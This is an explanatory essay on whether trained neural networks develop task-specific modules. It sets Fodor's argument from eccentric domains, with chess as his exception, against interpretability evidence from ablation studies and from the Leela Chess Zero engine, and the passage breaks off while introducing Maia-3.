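# Modularity in trained neural networks: when a narrow task domain has its own internal mechanism

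## What counts as a module in a trained network, and how one is tested for

A *module* is a part of a system that does one job and that someone could damage or change with little effect on other jobs. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into such parts. A car is fairly modular because a mechanic can remove the radio and the brakes still work. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over how modular minds are, and researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks.

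Modularity is most disputed for narrow skills such as playing chess, recognising faces and parsing sentences (working out how the words fit together). Each depends on information that is of little use elsewhere, and each has a narrow *domain*, the range of inputs or problems the skill deals with. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the inference from a narrow domain to a separate mechanism, and offered chess as a reason to distrust it. The inference is easier to check in neural networks because an experimenter can record every number inside one, switch off any part, and see which abilities suffer, which is impossible with a person.

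### How a network learns

A neural network is a very large calculation made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a connection strength called a weight, adds up the results and outputs one number. In the simplest designs, the neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

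Before training, a network's weights are random and its output is useless. Each training step gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. For a large language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict the next word or word fragment. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress how much structure this one objective produces without anyone programming it in.

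Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of *component*. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. In "a scared, winged creature", one head might copy the two adjectives to "creature", which helps in predicting the verb. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block holds thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time, combining the information the heads have moved there and adding associated facts. Both kinds of component read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. If h is that list, a layer first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h′ + MLP(h′). Any later component can therefore use what any earlier one added.

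Nothing in this procedure assigns a part to a task. The same rule and the same objective act on the whole network, whether the text in front of it is a recipe or a chess game. The term for this below is *general learning*. Designers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". (Some designers do build in separate compartments, but that is a different project from asking whether compartments appear unbidden.)

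A trained network may have parts dedicated to one task. Researchers usually look for a *circuit*, which is a small set of neurons or components, with their connections, that reproduces most of the model's performance on that task.

### Origin, location, independence

People who disagree about whether a skill is modular are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether a special process, inborn or otherwise, produced the skill, whether it occupies parts that nothing else uses, or whether its computation runs without drawing on or disturbing others. Fodor's stricter sense of "module" covers all three, since the nine marks listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) include innateness, fixed neural architecture and informational encapsulation (the system can use only its inputs and its own store of information).

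A function can have a usual location without having a learning process that works only there. Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) give the example of language in the brain in *Innateness and Emergentism*. In over 95% of normal adults, regions of the left hemisphere play a major role in producing language, and damage to specific sites there causes irreversible aphasia, a loss of language. Yet infants with the corresponding injuries go on to acquire language within the normal range. Other tissue can learn the job, so the usual location of language in adults is poor evidence of such a process. Elman, Bates and colleagues had made the general point in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), writing that nobody is entitled to leap "from 'special' content to 'special' mechanisms".

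The origin of a specialised part in an artificial network is hardly in dispute, because anyone can read the training procedure. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) describes a vision network that learned only to tell views of one image from views of other images, without category labels. Some of its units still came to respond most strongly to faces and others to scenes, and silencing each group caused different recognition failures. Because general learning can produce specialised parts, finding one reveals little about how it arose, and only examining the network itself can show whether general training produced any.

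Visibly separate clusters in a network's wiring may be only weak evidence that the clusters function independently. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested networks whose wiring was divided into modules to varying degrees, and found that the modules specialised in different sub-tasks only when the separation was extreme.

### From selectivity to double dissociation

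The easiest test is for *selectivity*, which means recording a unit's activity and checking whether it responds more strongly to one kind of input than to others. It is also the weakest test, because a unit can respond to an input without affecting the network's behaviour, just as a speedometer responds to a car's speed without controlling it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat selectivity as a proxy for what researchers want to know, which is how removing the unit changes behaviour.

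Experimenters test for a module by *ablation*, which means setting a part's output to zero or overwriting it, for instance with its average value. If removing part P ruins task A but leaves task B unaffected, the result is a single dissociation. This result can mislead in two ways. First, removing any large part of a network does some harm, so the damage may have nothing to do with P's function. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, control for this by also ablating a random set of parts with the same size and mix of types as the circuit, and counting only the extra damage from ablating the circuit. Second, task A may be more fragile, so that it fails first whichever part is removed.

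A *double dissociation* guards against that second trap. It requires another part, Q, whose removal produces the reverse pattern. The following example uses invented numbers for a network that scores 90% on both tasks when intact.

| Accuracy after ablation (invented numbers) | Rhyming | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Part P removed | 40% | 86% |
| Part Q removed | 84% | 35% |

Removing P lowers the rhyming score by 50 points and the arithmetic score by 4, while removing Q lowers arithmetic by 55 points and rhyming by 6. Fragility cannot explain both results, because rhyming would have to be the more fragile task in one and the less fragile in the other. If removing Q had instead left rhyming at 45% and arithmetic at 82%, both ablations would have damaged rhyming and largely spared arithmetic, and the sensible conclusion would be that rhyming is easily disrupted.

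Saha and colleagues turn the pattern into a single score. They subtract the larger of the two unintended drops from the smaller of the two intended ones, and count a negative result as zero. The table gives 50 − 6 = 44 points, or 0.44 on their scale, where 1 would be a perfect dissociation. The alternative bottom row gives zero, because one clean row is not enough for a positive score.

Neuroscientists regard double dissociation as the gold standard for identifying modules, but it can also mislead, as damaging a microprocessor shows. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* notes that this risk applies to double dissociations based on lesions made one at a time. If two parts can each do the other's job, removing only one won't reveal what it does.

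### Transfer and overlap

Ablation shows which parts a task needs. *Transfer* puts a more demanding question: can the circuit for one task do another task by itself?

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, run the test as follows. They pair each input with a corrupted version that changes the right answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They run the model on the first sentence, but everywhere outside the borrowed circuit they overwrite its activity with activity from the second. Only the borrowed circuit still carries the correct information. The score, which they call faithfulness, is the share of the gap between the two sentences that the circuit recovers:

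faithfulness = (score with the circuit − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

In another invented example, the model's preference for "are" over "is" is +4 on the clean sentence and −4 on the corrupted one. If the task's own circuit brings the preference back to +3, its faithfulness is 7/8, or about 0.88. If a circuit for addition brings it only to −3, that circuit's faithfulness is 1/8, or about 0.13, which makes it close to useless for grammar.

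A low score is limited evidence that two tasks use separate mechanisms. It means the circuit taken from one task lacks something the other needs, but two circuits could share half their components and still fail each other's tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared formal tasks, which test knowledge of the language itself, with functional tasks, which put language to some further use. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two different formal tasks and 0.14 between two different functional tasks. Across the two groups it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The scores across groups are lower, but they are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they first appear, because circuits transfer poorly even between tasks of the same kind.

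It is much quicker to list the members of two circuits and count how many they share. The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If circuits A and B have six components each and share four, they have eight distinct components between them, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5, even though each circuit shares two-thirds of its components with the other.

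Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends on the comparison. Two circuits that each took a random tenth of a network's parts would overlap by about 0.05. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. The search method can affect overlap more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used two standard methods to find component circuits for the same task, the two circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56.

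Low overlap does not establish independence either. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, regardless of how much it matters, and Kisako and colleagues suspect that the same few heavily used connections perform much of the computation for several tasks.

### Components, neurons and subspaces

All these tests require choosing which units to divide the network into, and the result can depend on that choice. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five language models, each with between 234 and 1,188 components but well over 200,000 MLP neurons. They measured *specificity*, which is how much more a task is harmed by removing its own circuit than by removing another task's. For circuits made of whole components, specificity averaged 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under the other. For circuits made of neurons, it averaged 29.4 and 26.8 points.

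Part of the reason is that an MLP block is large, and two tasks may use different neurons within it. Ablating the whole block removes both sets of neurons.

Neurons are specialised but hardly reused across examples of the same task, so they are not simply a better unit than components. In the typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for a single example belonged to the set that recurred across at least half the examples of that task, compared with around 80 to 90% of components. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) had proposed measuring specialisation and reuse separately, and here components are reused but hardly specialised.

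Even a single neuron can be the wrong unit to test, because it can mix signals from different tasks. Suppose a network carries signal A for one task and signal B for another on two neurons. Neuron 1 outputs half of A plus half of B, and neuron 2 outputs half of A minus half of B. If A is 6 and B is 2, the neurons output 4 and 2. Later layers can recover both signals exactly, since the sum of the outputs is A and the difference is B. But removing either neuron distorts both signals.

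| What is removed | Reading of A (should be 6) | Reading of B (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The sum of the neurons | 0 | 2 |
| The difference between them | 6 | 0 |

Removing either neuron damages both signals, so an experimenter who tests one neuron at a time finds no module. To remove the sum, the experimenter subtracts 3, the average of the two outputs, from each neuron. This leaves 1 and −1, which eliminates A and leaves B unchanged. Removing the difference eliminates B and leaves A unchanged. The two signals therefore show a double dissociation along the sum and difference directions, each of which involves both neurons.

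The sum and the difference are *directions* in the network's activity, and a set of such directions is a *subspace*. Each neuron in the example shows *mixed selectivity*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The same arrangement works with thousands of neurons. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer without entangling them. Barez and colleagues explain that the individual neuron is arguably a natural unit inside an MLP block, because the network applies its cut-off to each neuron separately there, but that no set of directions is favoured over another in the residual stream.

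Saha and colleagues search for modules first by sorting neurons into groups, then by allowing rotations, and finally by allowing directions that need not be at right angles. In one image model, they looked for one subspace for style (texture, palette) and another for content (what the picture shows). They then counted how many of each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its style. The style subspace had 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as the content subspace when neurons were sorted into groups, 7.2 times as many with rotations, and 16.1 times as many with the third method.

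This is still only evidence of selectivity, since nobody ablated anything in the image model. A freer search also has more chances to find a separation that the network doesn't use. To guard against this, Saha and colleagues evaluate on images kept out of the search and run control experiments, but only ablation can show that the network's behaviour depends on the subspaces the search finds.

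## Fodor's argument from eccentric domains, and chess as its exception

Fodor sets out the inference on pages 47 to 52 of *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), while arguing that perception is divided more finely than the traditional senses. He suggests that vision may contain separate mechanisms for colour, shape and face recognition, and that hearing may contain one that works out the grammar of what someone says. He is looking for evidence that such mechanisms exist.

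### Cows and sentences

Fodor first sets aside a trivial kind of specificity. Whatever mechanism people use to perceive cows is specific to cows if it is described only by that use. Nothing useful follows from this (page 48), because the same mechanism might also recognise earthquakes, sentences and three-masted ships.

Occasionally there is direct evidence. Fodor cites experiments from Haskins Laboratories, an American speech research centre, in which listeners heard the same snippet of sound as the start of a consonant within speech, and as a whistle or glide when it was played alone. This suggests a mechanism that switches on only for sounds the listener takes to be speech.

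Most skills have not been tested by such an experiment. For these, Fodor describes an indirect argument that he says cognitive scientists have relied on heavily. Some domains are *eccentric*, meaning that a system needs information specific to the domain to analyse it. The more eccentric a domain is, the more plausible it is that relatively special-purpose machinery handles it (page 49).

Fodor returns to the example of cows to explain the idea. Suppose people recognise a cow by measuring how closely what they see resembles a stored prototype, a sort of average cow. Then, he argues, a quite general device could recognise cows without a procedure specific to them. Given a prototype and a measure of similarity, it would compute a distance, and it would do the same for chairs or teapots if given a different prototype and measure.

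Sentences seem to be different. "The dog that chased the cats is tired" and "The dog that chased the cats are tired" differ by one word, and both closely resemble ordinary English sentences. To reject the second, a listener has to know that the verb goes with "dog" and not with the nearer word "cats". That knowledge comes from a theory of grammar, not from similarity to a typical sentence. Fodor thinks that whatever recognises sentences must be closely tuned to properties that only languages have, and so would be of little use for anything else. A special processor is therefore more plausible for sentences than for cows.

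A domain can require special information without requiring a special mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two things that people call modules: mechanisms that process mental representations, and bodies of representations about some subject, such as an inborn store of facts about possible languages. An eccentric domain is good evidence for a special store of information but weaker evidence for a special mechanism, since a general processor could in principle look up the rules of grammar just as the general cow-recogniser looks up its prototype. This distinction is harder to draw in an artificial network, because the same weights hold what the network has learned and carry out the calculation.

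### The chess exception

Fodor acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive and offers chess as a counterexample. Playing chess draws on a vast amount of information that is of no use elsewhere, "but nobody wants to postulate a chess faculty" (page 52). Although the domain is extremely eccentric, the natural assumption is that people play chess with the memory, attention and reasoning they use for everything else.

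That assumption is much older than Fodor. In faculty psychology, the tradition that divided the mind into powers such as memory and judgement, people always had far more abilities than faculties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives chess, balancing a chequebook and booking flights online as examples. An ability usually had its own faculty only if it was innate and could not be explained as a combination of other abilities. Chess seems unlikely to meet either condition.

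In an aside, Fodor then partly retracts the example. He writes that *almost* nobody wants to posit a chess faculty, and he mentions two possible reasons to hesitate. Recent progress in computer chess had come largely from specialised hardware, and chess is one of the few abilities that produce prodigies. Franz Joseph Gall, who around 1800 proposed separate faculties for abilities such as music and mathematics, would have counted the prodigies as evidence. Fodor says that chess qualifies as modular by Gall's criteria "if not by mine".

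Neither fact carries much weight. Engineers built the chess hardware for chess, so its existence shows that a dedicated mechanism can play well and leaves open whether a general learner would form one. A prodigy shows that one ability can run far ahead of the others, which is what a separate mechanism would predict. But chess is also a closed game with a few fixed rules, and a child can master it without the years of experience that law or medicine require. (How strong players and chess programs in fact choose their moves is a separate question, and a better source of evidence than either.)

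Fodor thinks many modular systems probably do work in eccentric domains, because the need for peculiar computations is a good reason to have a separate system. He has less support for inferring a modular system from an eccentric domain, which rests on nothing stronger than the maxim "specialized systems for specialized tasks". He prefers cases where there is independent evidence that a system is modular and its domain also turns out to be eccentric. The eccentricity then helps explain why the module exists, and having a module helps explain how such an odd domain can be handled efficiently.

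Fodor uses the inference to make a special processor for language more plausible, but within a few paragraphs he says how little it can support. It would therefore be a mistake to quote him only as its author or only as its critic.

### How much an eccentric domain is worth as evidence

Fodor can safely claim that if a skill has a module, its domain is probably eccentric, so P(eccentric given module) is high. But judging whether chess has a module requires P(module given eccentric), which could still be low, just as most tall people don't play professional basketball even though nearly all professional players are tall.

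What connects the two is Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds:

odds of a module after learning that the domain is eccentric = odds before × P(eccentric given module) / P(eccentric given no module)

The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors a module. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of skills with their own module have eccentric domains, and that 60% of skills without one do too. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the odds of a module were 1 to 4 beforehand (a probability of 20%), they become 1.5 to 4 (about 27%). An eccentric domain would then be evidence for a module, but only weak evidence.

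Almost everything depends on the second of those percentages. In the table below the first stays at 90% and the starting probability at 20%.

| Skills without a module that have eccentric domains | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a module |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |

Fodor's safe claim is as true in the top row as in any other, but an eccentric domain there is no evidence of a module, because skills without modules have eccentric domains just as often as skills with them.

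Chess bears on this second percentage. One counterexample can't establish that the percentage is high, but many other domains are like chess. Bridge, tax law, knitting patterns and the London bus network all require information that is of little use elsewhere, and few people would propose a faculty for any of them. If all of these lack modules, the truth is nearer the top of the table than the bottom. But whether they lack modules is in dispute, and intuitions about which faculties sound silly are weak evidence. In a trained network, an experimenter can look for the module itself.

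The same arithmetic supports Fodor's preference for independent evidence. Suppose an ablation experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if the skill has a module than if it doesn't. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that result alone raises the odds to 10 to 4, or 71%. Adding the eccentric domain raises them only to 15 to 4, or 79%, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether there is a module.

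### The nine marks, and whether learning can produce them

These probabilities also change with the meaning of "module", and Fodor's is demanding. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his nine marks:

1. The system handles a restricted range of subject matter.
2. It operates automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
3. Its intermediate steps are not open to consciousness.
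4. It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
5. It is encapsulated, so it cannot draw on most of what the person knows.
6. Its outputs are fairly simple, such as "dog" rather than "proton".
7. It has a fixed place in the brain.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways.
9. It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

A system counts as modular if it has most of the nine features to an interesting extent, and the most important is encapsulation. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently turned arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

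An eccentric domain supports at most the first mark, domain specificity, and only indirectly, because eccentricity is a property of the problem rather than of the device that solves it. It gives no particular reason to expect the device to be fast or to have a fixed place in the brain. Deliberate calculation in chess is slow and optional, and the player can usually report some of it, so it would lack several of the marks even if it drew only on chess knowledge.

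Fodor expected the marks of a module to occur together, and he expected modules to be largely innate. On about pages 36 to 37 he grants that learning could in principle build elaborate neural structure specific to one kind of task, but he thought it unlikely. That was a reasonable guess in 1983, when hardly anyone had seen a large network learn anything. If it is wrong, a separate mechanism for chess would not require a chess instinct, and the idea of a chess faculty would sound much less absurd. Trained networks offer a direct test, and the vision network whose face and scene units formed without labels already counts against Fodor's guess.

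### Modules defined by what they evolved to do

Evolutionary psychologists kept the word "module" but dropped most of the marks Fodor used to identify modules, along with his limit on where they occur. Fodor confined modules mainly to perception and language, and thought that reasoning and planning were general. The rival view, *massive modularity*, extends modules to reasoning. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001) describes a thoroughly modular mind, with modules of all sizes, down to "micromodules the size of a concept".

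The main argument is a stronger version of Fodor's maxim. A specialised mechanism tends to do its job better than a general one, so natural selection should have favoured specialised ones. A general mechanism also faces combinatorial explosion, in which the number of options grows too fast for it to consider them all. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* (2022) reports the argument that a creature would be paralysed if it had to evaluate every conceivable action.

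For ancient problems, such as recognising faces or following speech, this does strengthen the inference, because it supplies a process that would turn a special problem into a special mechanism. Fodor had only a maxim. But the argument from explosion shows less than its supporters want. Barrett and Kurzban argue in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) that a mechanism with a narrow function can embody information about its problem and so avoid the endless search. A general learner that had picked up the same information from experience would also avoid the search. The argument therefore gives a reason to have the information but, like Fodor's, doesn't show that a special mechanism is needed.

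Chess is far too recent for natural selection to have built anything for it. If a module must be an adaptation with its own evolutionary history, as Sperber recommends, then the eccentricity of chess can't be evidence for an evolved chess module. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that people play chess with systems that evolved for something else, perhaps for strategic dealings with other people. If they are right, the inference from eccentricity to a chess module fails because the modules people use in chess did not evolve for it.

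Sperber also has to explain what looks like general reasoning, since Fodor's account of chess depends on general reasoning existing. He suggests that many narrow devices compete for limited resources. In his example, he wakes up and sees a wet street, and one device concludes that it has rained. But if he remembers that the city washes the street on the first of the month, and that today is the first, he suspends the conclusion. No supervisor has to decide which facts matter, because more salient facts get more processing. The system as a whole can therefore be sensitive to context even though no single device is. Sperber says this is speculation. If he is right, the absence of a chess module would not be evidence for a single general reasoner.

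A dispute over a simple device shows a drawback of defining modules by function. The device takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p then q", and concludes "q". Fodor says it isn't encapsulated, because it works on beliefs about anything, from numbers to food. Sperber says it is a perfect module, because it works like a reflex and concludes "q" even when the rest of the mind has excellent evidence that q is false. On Sperber's view, the device is a module without an eccentric domain in Fodor's sense, so even the inference Fodor thought safe, from module to eccentric domain, has an exception.

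Barrett and Kurzban reply that the device does have a narrow domain, because it accepts only if–then statements. They define domains by the form of the input, not its subject, and on that definition every module has a restricted domain. But so does every other mechanism, as they more or less say themselves, since no mechanism can process every kind of information in every way. Both percentages in the likelihood ratio therefore rise to 100%, the ratio falls to 1, and a restricted domain is no longer evidence of modularity. Barrett and Kurzban accept something close to this. They say that asking whether a system is modular is not useful, and would rather ask what it computes.

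Fodor resisted defining modules by function alone because, in a line Sperber quotes from Fodor's later work, this would admit anything that "would have a proprietary box in a psychologist's information flow diagram". Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, in *Quo Vadis Modularity in the 1990s?*, agree with him on this, although they disagree with him about nearly everything else. Without the strict criteria, they say, "module" becomes a loose description that no longer predicts which parts of the mind can interact with which. This seems right as far as testing goes, because a claim that a skill has a module is only worth testing if some result could count against it.

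### Modules that form with practice

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith shifted the question from what a module is to when it appears. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), a summary of her book, she argues that modules form gradually from small biases that direct infants' attention to particular kinds of input. Karmiloff-Smith (1998) describes these starting points as "domain-relevant" and argues that they become domain-specific only through development. To take an invented example, a brain region that was good at following rapid changes in sound would be relevant to speech from the start, but it would also respond to rattles and birdsong until years of listening to people talk made it specific to speech.

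On her account, an eccentric domain becomes weaker evidence of innate specialisation. But it may become stronger evidence of a module in an adult with long experience of the domain, because experience can now produce one. If that is right, the amount of practice matters, and a grandmaster might have a module for chess that a beginner lacks, even though the domain is the same for both.

Barrett and Kurzban, who approach the question from evolution, reach a similar conclusion. They describe a process in which the brain "spawns" a new module for a heavily practised skill, partitioning off a task that the person meets often and whose instances closely resemble one another. They suppose that this capacity evolved because our ancestors depended on skills such as tracking animals and throwing weapons, and that it now works on reading, driving and chess. They point out that one developmental process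 can produce many separate results, just as a single process produces millions of hair follicles. They call the idea "highly plausible, if not likely", but add that their definition of a module doesn't require it.

If they are right, chess may not be an exception. The conditions for spawning a module are roughly an eccentric domain and a lot of practice, so experts in eccentric domains would quite often have one.

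The proposal and simple recruitment also lead to different predictions. If chess uses the machinery for social strategy, damage to that machinery should harm both skills, whereas if practice has created a separate chess module, a player could lose one skill and keep the other. A chess genius might also have very poor social skills, particularly if childhood hours spent on chess replaced practice with other children. But this last prediction is a weak test, because lack of practice would lead to poor social skills with or without a separate module.

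### Old parts in new combinations

Neural reuse is the most damaging reply to the inference. According to Michael Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010), brain circuits continue to acquire new uses after their original one is established. This does not require injury, and the circuit itself may change little beyond forming working connections with new partners.

On this view, a new skill can have a thoroughly eccentric domain without having any circuits of its own. Learning chess might link circuits that already serve spatial vision, memory for sequences and planning, and that keep those functions. Only the pattern of connections among them would be specific to chess. Skills without modules would then have eccentric domains very often, which lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1.

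Reuse would also weaken some of the evidence for modules. A practised skill often runs quickly and with little interference from the rest of what a person knows, which looks like partial encapsulation. Defenders of reuse have argued that a well-practised set of shared circuits could produce the same behaviour without a domain-specific module.

The view is testable. If chess and route-planning share parts, removing a shared part should harm both, and it should be hard to find a part whose loss ruins chess and leaves everything else alone. A clean double dissociation between them would count against reuse in this case. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence for reuse, because the experimenter might have divided the system into the wrong units. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to a stereo, whose wires are specialised but cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would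 not remove exactly one function. A module could likewise be scattered among circuits that do other things, and an experimenter who removed whole regions would mistake this arrangement for reuse.

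## Chess in expert players, chess engines and language models

Fodor assumed that people play chess with machinery they also use for other things. If he was right, the brain regions that experts rely on should also be used for other tasks. Barrett and Kurzban suspect that years of practice build separate machinery, in which case at least some of those regions should be used for little else. The human evidence comes mainly from brain scans and is indirect. Several researchers have tested chess-playing networks more directly by ablating their parts. Much less is known about how general language models play chess.

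### Experts in the scanner

The psychologist Merim Bilalić and his colleagues compared chess experts with novices using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They looked at the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. (Researchers dispute whether faces are its only business.)

*Many Faces of Expertise* (2011), by Bilalić, Langner and colleagues, describes three experiments on the fusiform face area. Full boards raised activity in this region more in experts than in novices. Isolated chess pieces did not, even though the experts had spent years looking at them. Scattering the pieces at random, which removed the usual relations between them, changed the response in experts but not in novices. This happened whatever task the players were doing, which suggests that the region responds to the look of a board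 even when the player isn't choosing a move. In *Revisiting the Role of the Fusiform Face Area in Expertise* (2016), Bilalić again found that full positions drew a stronger response from experts.

This is poor evidence for a chess faculty. The difference between experts and novices presumably comes from practice, and it appears in a region that everyone uses for faces, which is roughly what neural reuse predicts. The experiments also concern only the rapid perception of a whole position, and they don't show where in the brain players work out the consequences of a move.

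But the scans don't rule out a chess module either. The smallest volume an ordinary scanner can resolve contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate sets for faces and chess could lie side by side and look like one region. A raised response also shows only selectivity. Researchers would have to test the chess of players with damage to the region to learn whether experts need it for the game.

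### Networks that only play chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The method was general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so each network was dedicated to its game by design. The result leaves open what a single network would do if it had to learn all three, though AlphaZero is sometimes cited as proof that chess needs nothing special.

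A network trained only on chess is itself a chess module, so the useful question is what its parts do. Chess contains smaller problems, such as how knights move, whether a king is safe, and what the opponent will reply. A general learning method might give each problem its own part of the network or spread them all across it.

Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 360 attention heads. It passes a position through the layers once and outputs a probability for every legal move. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, much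 as a language model does for each word. Even without search, it plays very strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether this network works out future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. One of their puzzles shows the difference. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Judged by the first move alone, White has thrown away a knight. The move is good only because of what happens on h4 two turns later. (They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.)

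They first tested whether the network's choice depends on information stored at that later square. For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change, such as an added pawn, that ruined the winning idea. They ran the network on the original board but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. Then they measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

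In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. So a square that matters only in the future has a large effect on the move the network chooses now.

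Jenner and colleagues next looked for the heads that carry this information. The twelfth head in layer 12 often moves information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. They cut only that link by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

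The third test used a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. The probe identified the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This result would be weak evidence on its own, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. It is more convincing alongside the overwriting experiments, which changed what the network played.

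Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles to make look-ahead easy to find. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead in sharp tactical positions, but they give little evidence about quiet positions in which any sensible move will do.

### What the parts specialise in

Some of Leela's attention heads specialise by piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads by eye and found 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. Together these make up more than a fifth of all the heads. In puzzles where the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and they did the equivalent for the other pieces. This lowered the log odds of the correct move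 by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for a different piece from the one that moved had little effect.

That is close to a double dissociation, with knight heads mattering for knight moves and rook heads for rook moves, but it falls a little short because the main result pools knights, bishops and rooks. The specialization also should not be attributed entirely to general learning, because Leela's designers gave each square a code that lists which squares a piece could reach from it in one move. The division into knight, bishop and rook heads still came from training, but the network didn't have to learn how the pieces move.

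Look-ahead doesn't seem to be located in one part of the network. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by whether successive moves land on the same square, and found that different attention heads matter for different patterns. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probe was much less accurate at that distance.

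Cruz's results suggest that Leela has several overlapping look-ahead mechanisms that share some heads. Tests on only the first kind of puzzle might have led an experimenter to conclude that Leela has a look-ahead module in layer 12.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, divided a newer Leela network more finely. They trained substitute layers that reproduce each layer's output from a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction in the network's activity that represents something like "an enemy rook guards this square". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The average Jaccard overlap between the two lists was about 7%, meaning that the lists had roughly 13 features in common. Where the network gave one move a much higher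 probability, the overlap fell to 1.6%.

The two sets of features also had little effect on each other. In those confident positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but later features for the other move by under 2%. So the network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel.

Each set is a collection of features that work together for one move in one position, and a different collection is used in the next position, so it would be a stretch to call these sets modules in the sense used here. Their separation is also partly due to the network's design, because the last stage scores each move from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Anderson's idea of old parts in new combinations describes this rather well, even though the network only plays chess.

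Lin and colleagues also found that removing information from a network can understate how much that information matters, which is a risk in any ablation study. In one position White could give checkmate with the queen, supported by a bishop, and three features in different layers encoded the fact that the bishop covered the key square. Cutting the links that fed all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the network's activity strongly against the same features lowered it to 0.7%, though this goes beyond removal and may add a false signal. The network apparently holds similar information in several layers, so removing one copy has little effect.

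### Skill as a dial

If practice creates modules, a strong player should rely on more specialised parts than a weak one. Researchers can examine this with Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of every standard. It takes as input the player's rating on the Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should score about 91%. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the network's skill without changing its weights.

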